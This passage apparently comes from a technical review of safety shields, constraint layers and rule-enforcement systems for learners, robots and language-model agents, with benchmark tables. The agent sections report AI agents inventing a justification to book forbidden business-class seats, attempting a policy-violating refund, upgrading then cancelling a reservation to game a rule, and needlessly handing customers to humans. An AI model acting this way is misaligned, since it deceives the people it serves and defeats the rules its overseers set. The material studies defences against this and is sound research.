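Shi and colleagues describe the method as independent of the learning algorithm, and it uses only the policy's inputs and outputs, but its threshold depends on the particular policy. When they replaced the tuned thresholds with random ones, 11.7% of episodes were unsafe, more than with no shield. The safety proof covers only the linear controller acting alone, and the evidence for the controller and policy together comes from test runs. A shield moved to a policy from another learner therefore needs its threshold tuned and tested again, even if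 the machine and the safety rule are the same.

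## Networks trained on labelled data or demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues wrote of "other deep learning algorithms" in general, many of which involve no reward. In supervised learning, a network receives examples with the right answers attached, such as street photographs labelled "cyclist" or "traffic light", and training brings its answers closer to the labels. Such a network takes no actions, so a shield has nothing to block. But people can still write rules about its answers. A constraint layer, which is a fixed calculation after the network's last layer, enforces these rules by changing any output that breaks one.

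### Correcting a prediction

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that builds constraint layers from a text file. Each line holds one rule, written as a logical clause or a linear inequality. In the paper's street example, four clauses require every traffic light to be exactly one of red, yellow or green. In a medical example, a patient's highest haemoglobin reading must be at least as high as the lowest.

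The rule "A implies B" illustrates how a correction works. Let A be "cyclist" and B be "road user", and suppose a label counts as present when its score is above 0.5. For one photograph, the network gives A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.4, so it applies the label "cyclist" but not "road user", which breaks the rule.

One possible layer keeps A's score and replaces B's with the larger of the two:

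(0.8, max(0.8, 0.4)) = (0.8, 0.8)

B now passes any threshold that A passes, so the rule always holds. Projection is another option. It treats the rule as the inequality a ≤ b and moves the scores to the nearest pair that satisfies it. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give a formula for any single linear rule, which here becomes

(a, b) − ½ · max(0, a − b) · (1, −1) = (0.8, 0.4) − (0.2, −0.2) = (0.6, 0.6)

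Either way, the corrected output contains both labels. The two methods disagree, however, if the scores are 0.55 and 0.2. Taking the larger score gives (0.55, 0.55), so the output contains both labels, while projection gives (0.375, 0.375), so it contains neither. If the photograph shows a lamp post, the uncorrected network makes one mistake, taking the larger score makes two, and projection makes none. If it shows a cyclist, projection makes two mistakes and taking the larger score makes none. The layer therefore guarantees consistent labels, which can still be wrong.

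### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

Access to a finished network's outputs is enough to add a layer that corrects them. Someone who also controls training can include the layer then, so that the training loss measures the error of the corrected output.

Suppose the loss for a label that is present is −ln(score), and the photograph with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 does show a cyclist. Taking the larger score reduces the loss for B from 0.92 to 0.22. Once the network has found a cyclist, recognising a road user separately therefore reduces the loss less, and the network can use B's own score mainly to detect pedestrians and other road users.

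But the same layer can also train the network towards a wrong answer. Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian, and the network's scores are 0.3 for "cyclist" and 0.2 for "road user". The layer replaces the "road user" score with the cyclist score, 0.3. The loss for "road user" therefore pushes the cyclist score up, with a slope of 1/0.3 = 3.3, while the loss for "cyclist", −ln(1 − 0.3), pushes it down with a slope of only 1/0.7 = 1.4. The combined effect is to raise the cyclist score, and the network's own score for "road user" gets no training signal.

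One solution is to let the "cyclist" score stand in for the "road user" score only on training photographs that contain a cyclist. For a photograph of a pedestrian, the loss then raises the "road user" score and lowers the "cyclist" score, as it should. A correction that guarantees the rule can still interfere with learning, as the projections that blocked an actor's gradient did.

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, measured the benefit of training a network with a projection layer. The network had to solve minimization problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. After about 8 seconds of training with the layer, the objective values of its solutions were on average 0.2% above the optimum. A network trained with penalties for constraint violations, and given the layer only after training, was 2.2% above the optimum. With 50 seconds of training, the gap fell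 to 0.07% for the network trained with the layer, while longer training did not improve the other network.

A small example from the paper shows the difference between applying the rule after training and training with it as a layer. A network has to choose a number y no greater than x. The best answer would be x + 2 without the rule, but the best permitted answer is x − 2. If x is 5, a network trained without the rule learns to answer 7, and projection changes this to 5, the nearest permitted value. A network trained with the layer can learn to answer 3, which is the best permitted answer.

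These networks learned directly from the cost of their solutions, without labels. Labels usually obey the rules, so a network that fits them well needs few corrections and would probably lose less accuracy if a layer were added afterwards.

### Accuracy, running time and kinds of rule

Stoian and colleagues compare networks trained with constraint layers against networks without them on three tasks, where higher scores are better:

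| Task | Rules | Score without layer | Score with layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the functions of genes, 8 datasets | A hierarchy of labels | 0.225 | 0.241 |
| Detecting road events in video | 243 logical rules | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| Generating realistic tables of data, 5 datasets | Up to 31 linear inequalities | 0.430 | 0.458 |

The scores rose by 5% to 7% of their original values. These networks used the layer both during and after training, so the figures don't separate the gains due to better learning from those due to the correction itself. The figures also don't include running time.

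Min and Azizan measured both accuracy and time. They trained networks to reproduce a curve from 50 labelled points, with rules that excluded certain regions. The mean squared error was 0.16 with their layer, 1.85 without it, and 2.36 for a network trained with penalties for violations. However, the labelled points lay between −1.2 and 1.2, while the curve ran from −2 to 2, so much of the improvement probably came from the information the rules added about the unlabelled parts.

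The layer increased the time to process the test set from 0.14 to 0.88 milliseconds and the training time from 2.2 to 5.6 seconds. The relative slowdown was greater in a task with 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, where processing took 21 times as long as with a plain network and training took 17 times as long. Even so, processing took only 6.7 milliseconds.

Min and Azizan's layer handles linear rules that can change with the input, but it allows no more rules than the network has outputs, counting a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity as one rule. One formula enforces all the rules at once. When the layer corrects a violation, it moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the rules that already hold, so fixing one rule never breaks another. They also prove that if a plain network can approximate a function that obeys the rules, so can the corrected network. Like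 the theorem of Oh and colleagues about the best safe policy, this result does not guarantee that training will find that function.

The layer that Grontas and colleagues built accepts any convex set of permitted outputs, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted outputs is also permitted. It finds the nearest permitted output by repeating a small calculation, typically for 50 rounds. It satisfies equations exactly, but after a limited number of rounds it can still violate an inequality slightly, so a safety rule would need a margin. With 1,000 variables and 1,000 rules, the network and its layer took 6.3 milliseconds per problem, while a conventional solver took about 10 seconds.

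Many safety rules are not convex. A robot may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes goes through it. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles such rules by dividing the permitted outputs into convex pieces. A second network estimates which piece is nearest, and a layer projects the output onto that piece. If the estimate is wrong, the correction may be larger than necessary, but the output still obeys the rule because every piece contains only permitted outputs.

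### From one output to a series of decisions

A network that labels photographs does not affect which photograph comes next, so a rule layer can check each label on its own, and the multi-step part of shielding does not apply to supervised prediction. Checking each output on its own is not enough for a network that drives, because each action affects which actions are safe later. The rule "do not hit the obstacle on this move" would let the vehicle from the first section accelerate until a crash is unavoidable.

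Chung and Kousik show that, to cover later states, the layer must first be given a set of states in which a suitable controller can always keep the system. For the current state, their program works out which actions lead back into this set, and the layer projects the network's output onto those actions. The same steps define a shield's safe action set, so the layer becomes a shield within the network.

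A test of the layer used a simple model of an object that a controller pushes along a line. The network learned to copy a reference controller that sometimes left the safe set. Without the layer, it copied the controller almost perfectly, including its violations. An earlier method repaired these violations after training, but the error then rose to 0.8. With the layer, the network was safe throughout training and ended with an error of 0.3. Some error is unavoidable because a safe network cannot copy the reference controller's violations.

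Obtaining the safe set is the hard part. When Chung and Kousik used sets that a program had learned and formally verified, none of 3,000 short runs broke a rule. With an unverified learned set, 0.67% of runs broke the safety rule, and 0.17% reached a state where the layer could find no permitted action. That set required 13,251 convex pieces, although the object's state is only two numbers.

Min and Azizan avoid computing such a set by using a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a system may approach danger and tightens the limit as it gets closer. A person designs this function from a known model of how the system moves. They tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two obstacles. A fixed, hand-designed controller corrected by a filter had an average cost of 948 per run, with no violations. A network trained with a layer that enforces the limit averaged 519, also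 with no violations. A network without this layer averaged 422 but violated the limit. The difference between 948 and 519 includes the benefit of training itself, since the hand-designed controller did not learn.

A network can also output a whole plan at once, including later states. Grontas and colleagues planned routes for groups of vehicles this way, with equations that link each position to the next and limits on speed and acceleration. For a single vehicle, the plans covered up to 750 steps. The method cannot yet enforce a rule against collisions between vehicles, because that rule is not convex. It also assumes that the vehicles will move exactly as the equations predict.

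### How an intervention can confuse an imitator

Imitation learning is supervised learning in which the examples are demonstrations. A person operates a robot while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions, and a network then learns to predict the person's next movements. Many recent systems are diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise. Vision-language-action models also take written instructions as input and are often trained on many tasks and robots.

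A shield, or safety filter, can protect a policy trained on demonstrations like any other, but it may make the robot worse at its task. The network has learned what to do in situations that appear in the demonstrations. If the filter pushes the arm aside to avoid someone's hand, the cameras may show a view that no demonstration contained, and the robot's next movement may make little sense. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that the large collections of robot demonstrations were recorded without such filters.

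Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step in familiar situations and a 5% chance in unfamiliar ones. It completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. If a filter's detour makes 20 of those steps unfamiliar, the success rate falls to

0.999⁸⁰ × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 33%

even though the filter may have prevented every collision.

A reinforcement learner that trains with its shield on can learn to avoid detours or recover from them, because they reduce its reward. An imitation learner receives no reward, and in most applications it stops learning before anyone adds the shield. It can therefore repeat the same blocked movement indefinitely, like the agents in Safety Gym that kept returning to a hazard.

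### The same filter on a weak and a strong policy

Nakamura tested one filter on two diffusion policies that control a real robot arm. The task was to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The motion of sweets inside a soft bag is hard to describe with equations, so the filter relies on a world model trained on 1,300 recorded runs. The robot moved at random in 1,000 of them, an operator lifted the bag safely in 150, and the operator spilled some sweets in the other 150.

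Before each movement, the filter predicts the next latent state and estimates whether the robot could still avoid a spill from there. If the estimate is too low, a separate safety policy takes over. Nakamura used the filter unchanged on both diffusion policies, without training it on either.

The weak policy learned from 100 demonstrations in which the operator lifted the bag by its closed end. The bag's opening was sealed from the inside, so nothing fell out and the demonstrations looked harmless. The strong policy learned from 100 demonstrations in which the operator held an open bag by the middle without spilling anything. Nakamura recorded 15 runs of each policy with the filter and 15 without it, counting only runs in which the robot got hold of the bag.

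Without the filter, the weak policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of runs, often losing about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 26.4%, or 4 of the 15 runs. Three of those spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The strong policy spilled one Skittle with the filter and one without it, and the filter didn't stop the policy from lifting the bag.

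This is good evidence that a filter can move between policies without retraining. It is weaker evidence about task performance, because the weak policy was measured by the number and size of spills, not by whether the robot finished lifting the bag. A filter that held the bag still on the table would score perfectly on both measures. The strong policy's results don't resolve this either, because that policy rarely did anything that needed correcting.

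The filter also depended on its world model's training data. Nakamura took a movement known to cause spills and replayed it with unfamiliar bags. The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. For one of these, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The world model had probably recognised a similar bag but predicted its movement incorrectly.

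### Braking along the intended path

Römer and colleagues designed a filter that keeps a robot in familiar situations. The filter can slow or stop the robot, but it never changes its path.

A diffusion policy proposes several movements at once, and the program joins them into a smooth path. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter checks a plan to continue briefly along this path and then make an emergency stop without leaving it. It calculates everywhere the robot could be during that time and everywhere a nearby person could reach, given limits on human speed and measurement error. If these regions don't overlap, the robot continues. Otherwise it carries out the last emergency stop that passed the check. By the same induction argument as before, the robot always has a safe stop available.

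Some tasks, such as taking a block from someone's hand, require contact. For these, the filter allows regions to overlap if the robot would touch the person with too little energy to cause pain or injury.

Römer and colleagues first tested the filter in simulation, with an object moving across the table while the robot worked. The policies had learned from 200 demonstrations per task. The table shows success rates over 100 runs:

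| Control method | Lift a block | Move a can | Fit a square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Path planner, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Path-consistent filter, no contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| Path-consistent filter, gentle contact | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The control barrier function pushes the robot aside when something approaches, and the policy almost never recovered from this. Braking along the path had almost no effect on success, but the path planner reduced the average success rate from 91% to 70% even with the filter off. Römer and colleagues attribute this drop mostly to small errors in converting the gripper's intended positions into joint angles.

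The next experiments used a real robot arm near people, with policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task. Each row below compares 30 runs with the filter and 30 without it. In the feeding task, the runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth.

| Task | Policy | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Time in an unsafe state, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks beside a person | Diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
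| Take a block from a hand | Diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Take a block from a hand | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Put a fork in a mouth | Diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With the filter on, the robot was never in an unsafe state. The figures in the last column count every moment when contact was possible and the robot was moving too fast for it to be safe. They are not collision rates, because they include moments when no contact occurred.

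On the sorting task, a control barrier function reduced success to 43%. As in simulation, detours did more harm than delays, but the drop was much smaller than in simulation, where this method almost always failed. The size of the harm depends on the task and the set-up, and perhaps on how carefully the filter is tuned.

SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, had difficulty with sorting and feeding, so Römer and colleagues tested it only on taking a block from a hand. It succeeded in 24 of 30 runs with the filter and 23 without it. The result shows that the filter can work with such a model, and the model's size doesn't add to the time a safety check takes, which averaged 0.2 milliseconds. But this was one model on one task, and this filter avoids the detours most likely to cause trouble, so the result doesn't show whether broad training helps these models recover when a filter does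 push them off course.

The policy must also still work when the filter makes the robot wait. In the real tasks, Römer and colleagues gave the policy only camera images and joint angles, so its inputs did not show how fast the robot was moving. In simulation, the policy received positions from the last two steps and could have inferred speed from them, but the filter still did not harm performance.

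After braking, the robot can continue only if the obstacle moves out of its path. A person usually moves a hand away, but a box left on the path would stop the robot permanently, and Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work. The method also needs a machine that is safe when it stops, which rules out an aircraft in flight.

Other researchers build the safety rule into the diffusion process by projecting the movements onto a safe set while the noise is being removed. This resembles a constraint layer, except that it acts many times before the output is ready. According to Römer and colleagues, these methods still change the policy's behaviour, and they require so much computation that they have been limited to simple systems or to planning in advance.

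### Demonstrations that include interventions

When detours are unavoidable, the natural remedy is to include them in the training data. Operators could record demonstrations with the filter switched on, so that the data includes both the filter pushing the arm aside and the operator returning it to the task. Recordings of the policy's own filtered runs would be less useful because they would also contain its mistakes after each intervention.

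The records should contain the executed action, because an imitator copies the recorded action. If the operator tries to move the arm through someone's hand and the filter stops it, recording the attempt would teach the network to repeat it. Unlike PPO, an imitator could therefore use the memory in Zhang and colleagues' method unchanged.

The network's inputs must also include the information that led the filter to intervene. If the filter uses a sensor that the policy lacks, two identical camera images can be paired with different actions, one to continue and one to stop, and the network may learn a compromise between them. The water-tank learner needed the shield's internal state as an extra input for a similar reason.

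## Rules enforced on language-model agents

A language model only writes text, so a language-model agent needs software that connects the model to tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to cancel an order, and the software runs it and returns the result as text. A tool call is therefore an action in the same sense as braking or holding speed, and a program that checks each call before it runs can act as a shield. As with most robot imitators, the model has usually finished training before anyone adds the rules.

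### Trigger, check and enforcement

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules to enforce on language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement step is to ask the user for confirmation.

The trigger and check in an AgentSpec rule together correspond to the condition in rule-interposing learning. The AgentSpec rule describes bad actions rather than recommending actions to take, and its last part specifies the response, which can be to stop the agent, run a fixed substitute, ask a person, or have the model reconsider.

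Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a household-robot benchmark with hazardous instructions, such as to pour a mug of water onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out 0% to 79% of these instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. The rules also kept a driving system within the law in all eight traffic scenarios, but they did so by adjusting a motion planner's settings, such as the following distance.

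### A refund, step by step

Many business rules concern the order of events. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C to enforce them. One set of test tasks involves an online shop. Its agent must identify a customer before doing anything else, and may send a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. In simplified form, the rules are:

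before get_order(order): find_user(email) must have returned the order's owner

refund(order, method): method must be the one used for the order, or a gift card

One test customer wants to return a whole order that she paid for by credit card and get the refund through PayPal. Suppose the model starts by looking up the order. Agent-C finds no identity check in its record of earlier calls and rejects the lookup. The model then calls the identity tool, and the shop's database confirms that the customer owns the order, so the same lookup now passes. When the model tries to send the refund to PayPal, Agent-C finds the card payment in the database and rejects the call.

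In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C attempted the PayPal refund, although its instructions included the policy. With Agent-C, it declined and passed the customer to a human.

Agent-C can intervene while a model is still writing if it has access to the model's probabilities. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens, drawing each one from a probability distribution. Agent-C has the model write the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. A logic solver then checks the complete call against the rules. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model draw again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.

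Suppose the model would request a refund with probability 0.7, check the customer's identity with probability 0.2, and ask a question with probability 0.1. If the rules forbid the refund and the model redraws until an option passes, the other two have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, ignoring the penalty. This has the same effect as masking, but nobody has to list the permitted calls in advance.

Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to ask the model for a whole new call. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, both followed every rule. But requesting new calls lowered success from 42% to 37% on retail tasks and from 39% to 37% on airline tasks, and roughly doubled the amount of text the model produced.

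### What takes the place of a safe action set

The vehicle in the first section had three actions, but a tool call can contain almost any text, so the checker usually has to wait until the agent proposes a call. There is also rarely a model of the environment, because nobody has a list that covers everything a customer might say or a website might return. Without a model, a program cannot work backwards from failures to find the safe states, so whoever writes the rules has to foresee most of the problems.

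Agent-C looks ahead in a limited way, allowing a call if some continuation of the record could satisfy all the rules. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", the agent may open a file because it could close the file later. A shield computed from a safety game would also have to account for the close command failing. If the model tries to end the session with the file still open, Agent-C can mark the session as an error, but it cannot guarantee that the file gets closed.

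A language-model agent can often safely do nothing, which a moving vehicle cannot. If the model produces no permitted call within the retry limit, Agent-C issues an error message and leaves the customer's order unchanged. Rules of the form "never do this before that" are therefore fairly easy to guarantee for any model, as long as the rules and the information they use are correct.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) computes a shield from a game. Language models first translate a written manual, such as a company's travel policy, into temporal logic. A program then builds a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their outcomes. The program identifies calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and calls that bring the task closer to completion.

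This game represents the written procedure, so it needs no detailed model of airlines or hotels. But another language model has to translate the task and any free-text results into the game's terms, and an error in that translation would give the shield wrong information, just as a faulty sensor would. The shield also normally prevents the agent from finishing while required steps remain, but on one benchmark it lifts this restriction after 25 calls.

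### Explaining a refusal

Given an explanation of why an action was blocked, a language model can try a different one without any change to its parameters, unlike a robot policy that keeps repeating a blocked movement.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule checker with five Qwen models of different sizes. The checker stopped every forbidden call. Adding the violated rule and a hint to each refusal raised task success for four of the five models, compared with a bare refusal. Success with these explanations did not differ significantly from success without a checker.

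Anand and colleagues describe what can happen without guidance. In one task, a user asks for a business-class flight that the travel policy forbids, so the agent should book economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 of those the agent never booked a flight. In another task, a language model acting as judge misread the policy and blocked 50 calls in a row.

The wording of a refusal also affects what an agent does next. The booking tool's own error message mentions that business class requires an urgent business need, and agents without a shield often responded by inventing one. MENTOR instead suggests the same booking in economy.

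*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) guides the agent before it acts. The model writes a plan as a diagram of steps and branches, and a program verifier checks that every path through it follows the rules. If the check fails, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to eight times. The agent can still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call.

With verified plans alone, there were 12 violations on 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and raised the share of tasks completed without one from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash.

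### The same rules on different models

Kamath and colleagues applied the same rules to five models on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The table shows how often the unguarded agents followed every rule and how success changed with Agent-C. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without a violation.

| Model | Retail: rules kept, unguarded | Retail: success, unguarded → Agent-C | Airline: rules kept, unguarded | Airline: success, unguarded → Agent-C |
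|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 11% → 42% | 35% | 12% → 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 17% → 53% | 31% | 15% → 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 26% → 53% | 35% | 17% → 36% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% → 74% | 71% | 38% → 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 77% → 80% | 70% | 42% → 44% |

With Agent-C, every model kept the rules in every task. The safety argument predicts this, because the test counts violations of the rules that the program enforces. Success rates rose by 18 to 35 percentage points for the Qwen models and by 2 to 5 points for the two stronger models.

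He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, which included airline and retail work and a third benchmark, Toolathlon, with longer jobs such as editing files. They also translated their rules into AgentSpec's format. Each cell below gives the success rate without a guard, with AgentSpec and with Soteria, again counting only tasks without a violation:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
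|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34%, 50%, 60% | 20%, 19%, 35% | 2%, 0%, 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28%, 36%, 62% | 34%, 32%, 46% | 2%, 0%, 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30%, 26%, 70% | 32%, 30%, 56% | 5%, 2%, 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, 56%, 88% | 46%, 38%, 90% | 12%, 9%, 19% |

Soteria prevented all violations with every model. The strongest model, Opus, gained the most on retail tasks. Without a guard, it often collected the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. The plan specified which change to make and when, so much of the gain probably came from planning rather than from blocking calls.

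AgentSpec better shows the effect of blocking without a plan. On airline tasks, it raised success for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini but slightly lowered it for Haiku. On retail tasks, success fell for all four models. Many of these differences are only a few tasks, and the main results come from one attempt per task. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, success averaged 35% without a guard, 48% with AgentSpec and 51% with Soteria, which had only three planning attempts in this test. AgentSpec therefore seems to help that model, but Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is uncertain.

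Agents with AgentSpec still broke a rule in 7% to 54% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. One likely reason is that AgentSpec's format could not express everything in the original rules. The makers of a rival system translated the rules into that format, and AgentSpec's own designers might have done it better.

MENTOR's effect also depended on the model. The share of banking tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1, but only from 82% to 90% for Qwen3.6. These agents received the shield's advice as text. A version that masked forbidden tokens and made recommended ones more likely raised Llama's score to only 43%. On another benchmark, however, Llama sometimes made little use of advice given as text, and the token version helped it more.

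Counting only rule-abiding runs as successes can hide a drop in how many tasks an agent completes. Opus completed 30% of Toolathlon tasks without a guard, counting runs that broke rules, but only 19% with Soteria. Haiku's completion rate fell from 16% to 9%. Soteria's planning also raised the average cost of running Opus on airline tasks from $0.32 to $0.80 per task.

### Keeping a rule and preventing harm

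An agent can break a rule without doing damage. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which a user tries to get something forbidden, such as another customer's order details. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 76% of the retail tasks but completed the harmful goal in 29%.

With Agent-C, both figures fell to zero for every model. The zero for harm adds little information, because Kamath and colleagues count harm only if the agent also breaks a rule. An agent that followed every rule would score zero for harm even if it caused damage that no rule covered.

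Rules can also flag harmless actions. Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, and it wrote code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. Most of the unflagged programs lacked the flaw that the instructions had asked for.

An airline task from He and colleagues shows how an agent might satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. The policy allows customers to cancel a business-class reservation. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, and the benchmark gave the agent full credit. He and colleagues consider the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. The agent also skipped a required check on whether any flights had already taken place, so their monitor would have blocked the cancellation at first.

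But their formal rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and made the missing check would appear to satisfy the rule. To prevent this, the rule would have to refer to the cabin class before the upgrade.

Checks on tool calls also miss harm done through words. MENTOR, for example, cannot stop an agent from giving a customer false information in a message.

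### Missing and mistaken rules

Enforcing a formal rule guarantees compliance with the written policy only if the rule translates the policy correctly. He et al. had a language model draft their rules, then checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They ended up with 98 rules. While auditing the results, they still had to correct some rules and add missing ones. They do not report how many they corrected or added, so the error rate is unknown.

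Wang and colleagues report that rules written entirely by a language model, OpenAI's o1, caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports 96% precision and 71% recall, meaning that nearly everything the rules blocked was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. Elsewhere the paper describes the 96% as the share of hazards stopped, which is inconsistent with the 71% recall.

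Some of these rules were too narrow. One protected only the system files named in its examples, and another limited speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering a houseplant.

Stronger models may write better rules. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to translate manuals into rules, while a second model generated test cases and a third settled disagreements. When weaker models did the translation, the resulting agents were less compliant. A translation can agree with the test cases and still be wrong, because the models could all miss the same requirement.

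### If the rules stayed on during training

AgentSpec, Agent-C, Soteria and MENTOR all act on models that are no longer learning, so blocked calls cannot distort a training update. That problem would return if developers trained a language model by reinforcement learning with the rules enforced. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this. *SiLR* (2026) comes close, because it simulates the effect of an agent's proposed action on a power grid before allowing it, and its graded verdicts can also serve as a training signal. But that signal rewards good proposals, which is different from changing which actions take effect during training.

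Developers often train language models with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. As *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) explains, GRPO follows PPO in weighting each token by a ratio:

ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that generated the text

The mask has to appear in both probabilities in PPO's ratio. In the earlier example, masking the refund raises the probability of the identity check from 0.2 to 2/3. If the program includes the mask only in the denominator, the ratio starts at 0.2 / 0.667 = 0.3 instead of 1. With PPO's usual limits on the ratio, the update would ignore the token in below-average answers and give it too little weight in above-average ones.

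If the program leaves the mask out of both probabilities, their ratio starts at 1, but the updates drift as they do in a REINFORCE learner that samples with a mask and updates without one. GRPO's comparison with the group average would not reliably remove this drift, because that average covers whole conversations rather than this one step. If conversations in which the mask blocks a refund tend to get below-average rewards, the update would make the model more likely to attempt the refund.

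Blocking a call after the model has finished writing it, and returning an explanation, would avoid this mismatch because the model would have written every token of the proposed call. Training would still need a penalty to discourage forbidden calls, as with other learners that record their proposals, especially if each refusal came with a useful suggestion.

Replacing the model's tool call with one it would almost never write could also destabilize training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines training on text that the current model has become very unlikely to produce. With loose limits on the probability ratio, training collapsed unless the update excluded the text that followed certain highly improbable tokens. Excluding only the tokens themselves did not help. The experiment did not involve safety rules, but the text after a forced tool call could have a similar effect.

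## Experiments that would test transfer directly

A direct test of Zhang and colleagues' claim would change the learner while keeping the shield and the task the same. Most existing studies differ from one another in all three. Krasowski and colleagues come closest, but they compare methods on only two small control tasks, and they call for common benchmarks and harder tasks.

The following design is a proposal. In each task, every shield forbids exactly the same actions, and researchers vary everything else.

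### Sixteen combinations for discrete actions

The discrete part uses DQN, REINFORCE, PPO and a discrete version of SAC. Each trains under four conditions:

| Condition | What the environment receives | What the learner records |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | The proposed action | The proposed action |
| Masking | An action chosen from the safe ones | The same action |
| Replacement, proposal recorded | The proposal if safe, otherwise a substitute | The proposed action |
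| Replacement, execution recorded | The proposal if safe, otherwise a substitute | The executed action |

With five tasks and ten training runs per combination, this makes 4 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 800 runs.

Masking and random replacement execute the safe actions with different probabilities, as in the vehicle example in the first section, so the two shields would differ in behaviour as well as in what the learner records. To remove the difference in behaviour, the replacement shield can redraw from the policy until it gets a safe action, which gives the same probabilities as masking. For DQN, the substitute can be the safe action with the highest estimated value. All three shielded conditions then behave alike for a given network, and only the learning update differs.

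Every agent, shielded or not, should receive the same observations and train for the same number of steps. Each combination of algorithm and shield also needs its own tuning, with the same number of trials and with seeds not used in the final test. Markgraf and colleagues tuned each algorithm without a shield and used those settings for the shielded agents too, which may favour the unshielded agents.

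Changing a single setting can change how methods rank. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared methods that discourage unsafe behaviour in simulated robots. On one task, the researchers lowered PPO's clip, which limits how far an update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. This raised the reward of three PPO-based methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had scored higher before the change.

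### Measuring the interaction

The main quantity of interest is the interaction, meaning how much the shield's effect on return differs between algorithms:

effect(A) = return of A with the shield − return of A without it

interaction(A, B) = effect(A) − effect(B)

The numbers in this table are invented. A score of 0 stands for random safe behaviour and 100 for the best safe policy, which a program can calculate exactly if the task is small.

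| Algorithm | No shield | With shield | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 50 | 75 | +25 |
| REINFORCE | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| PPO | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Discrete SAC | 60 | 85 | +25 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | +10 |

The shield's average effect is positive, but it harms PPO. Its effects on DQN and PPO differ by 25 − (−15) = 40 points, an interaction four times the size of the average effect.

The scale itself can create an apparent interaction between shield and algorithm. An algorithm that scores 95 without a shield has almost no room to improve, so the shield will seem to help it less than it helps the others. The tasks therefore have to be hard enough that no unshielded learner comes close to 100. Unshielded agents may also score above 100 by breaking the rule, so their returns are hard to interpret without their violation counts.

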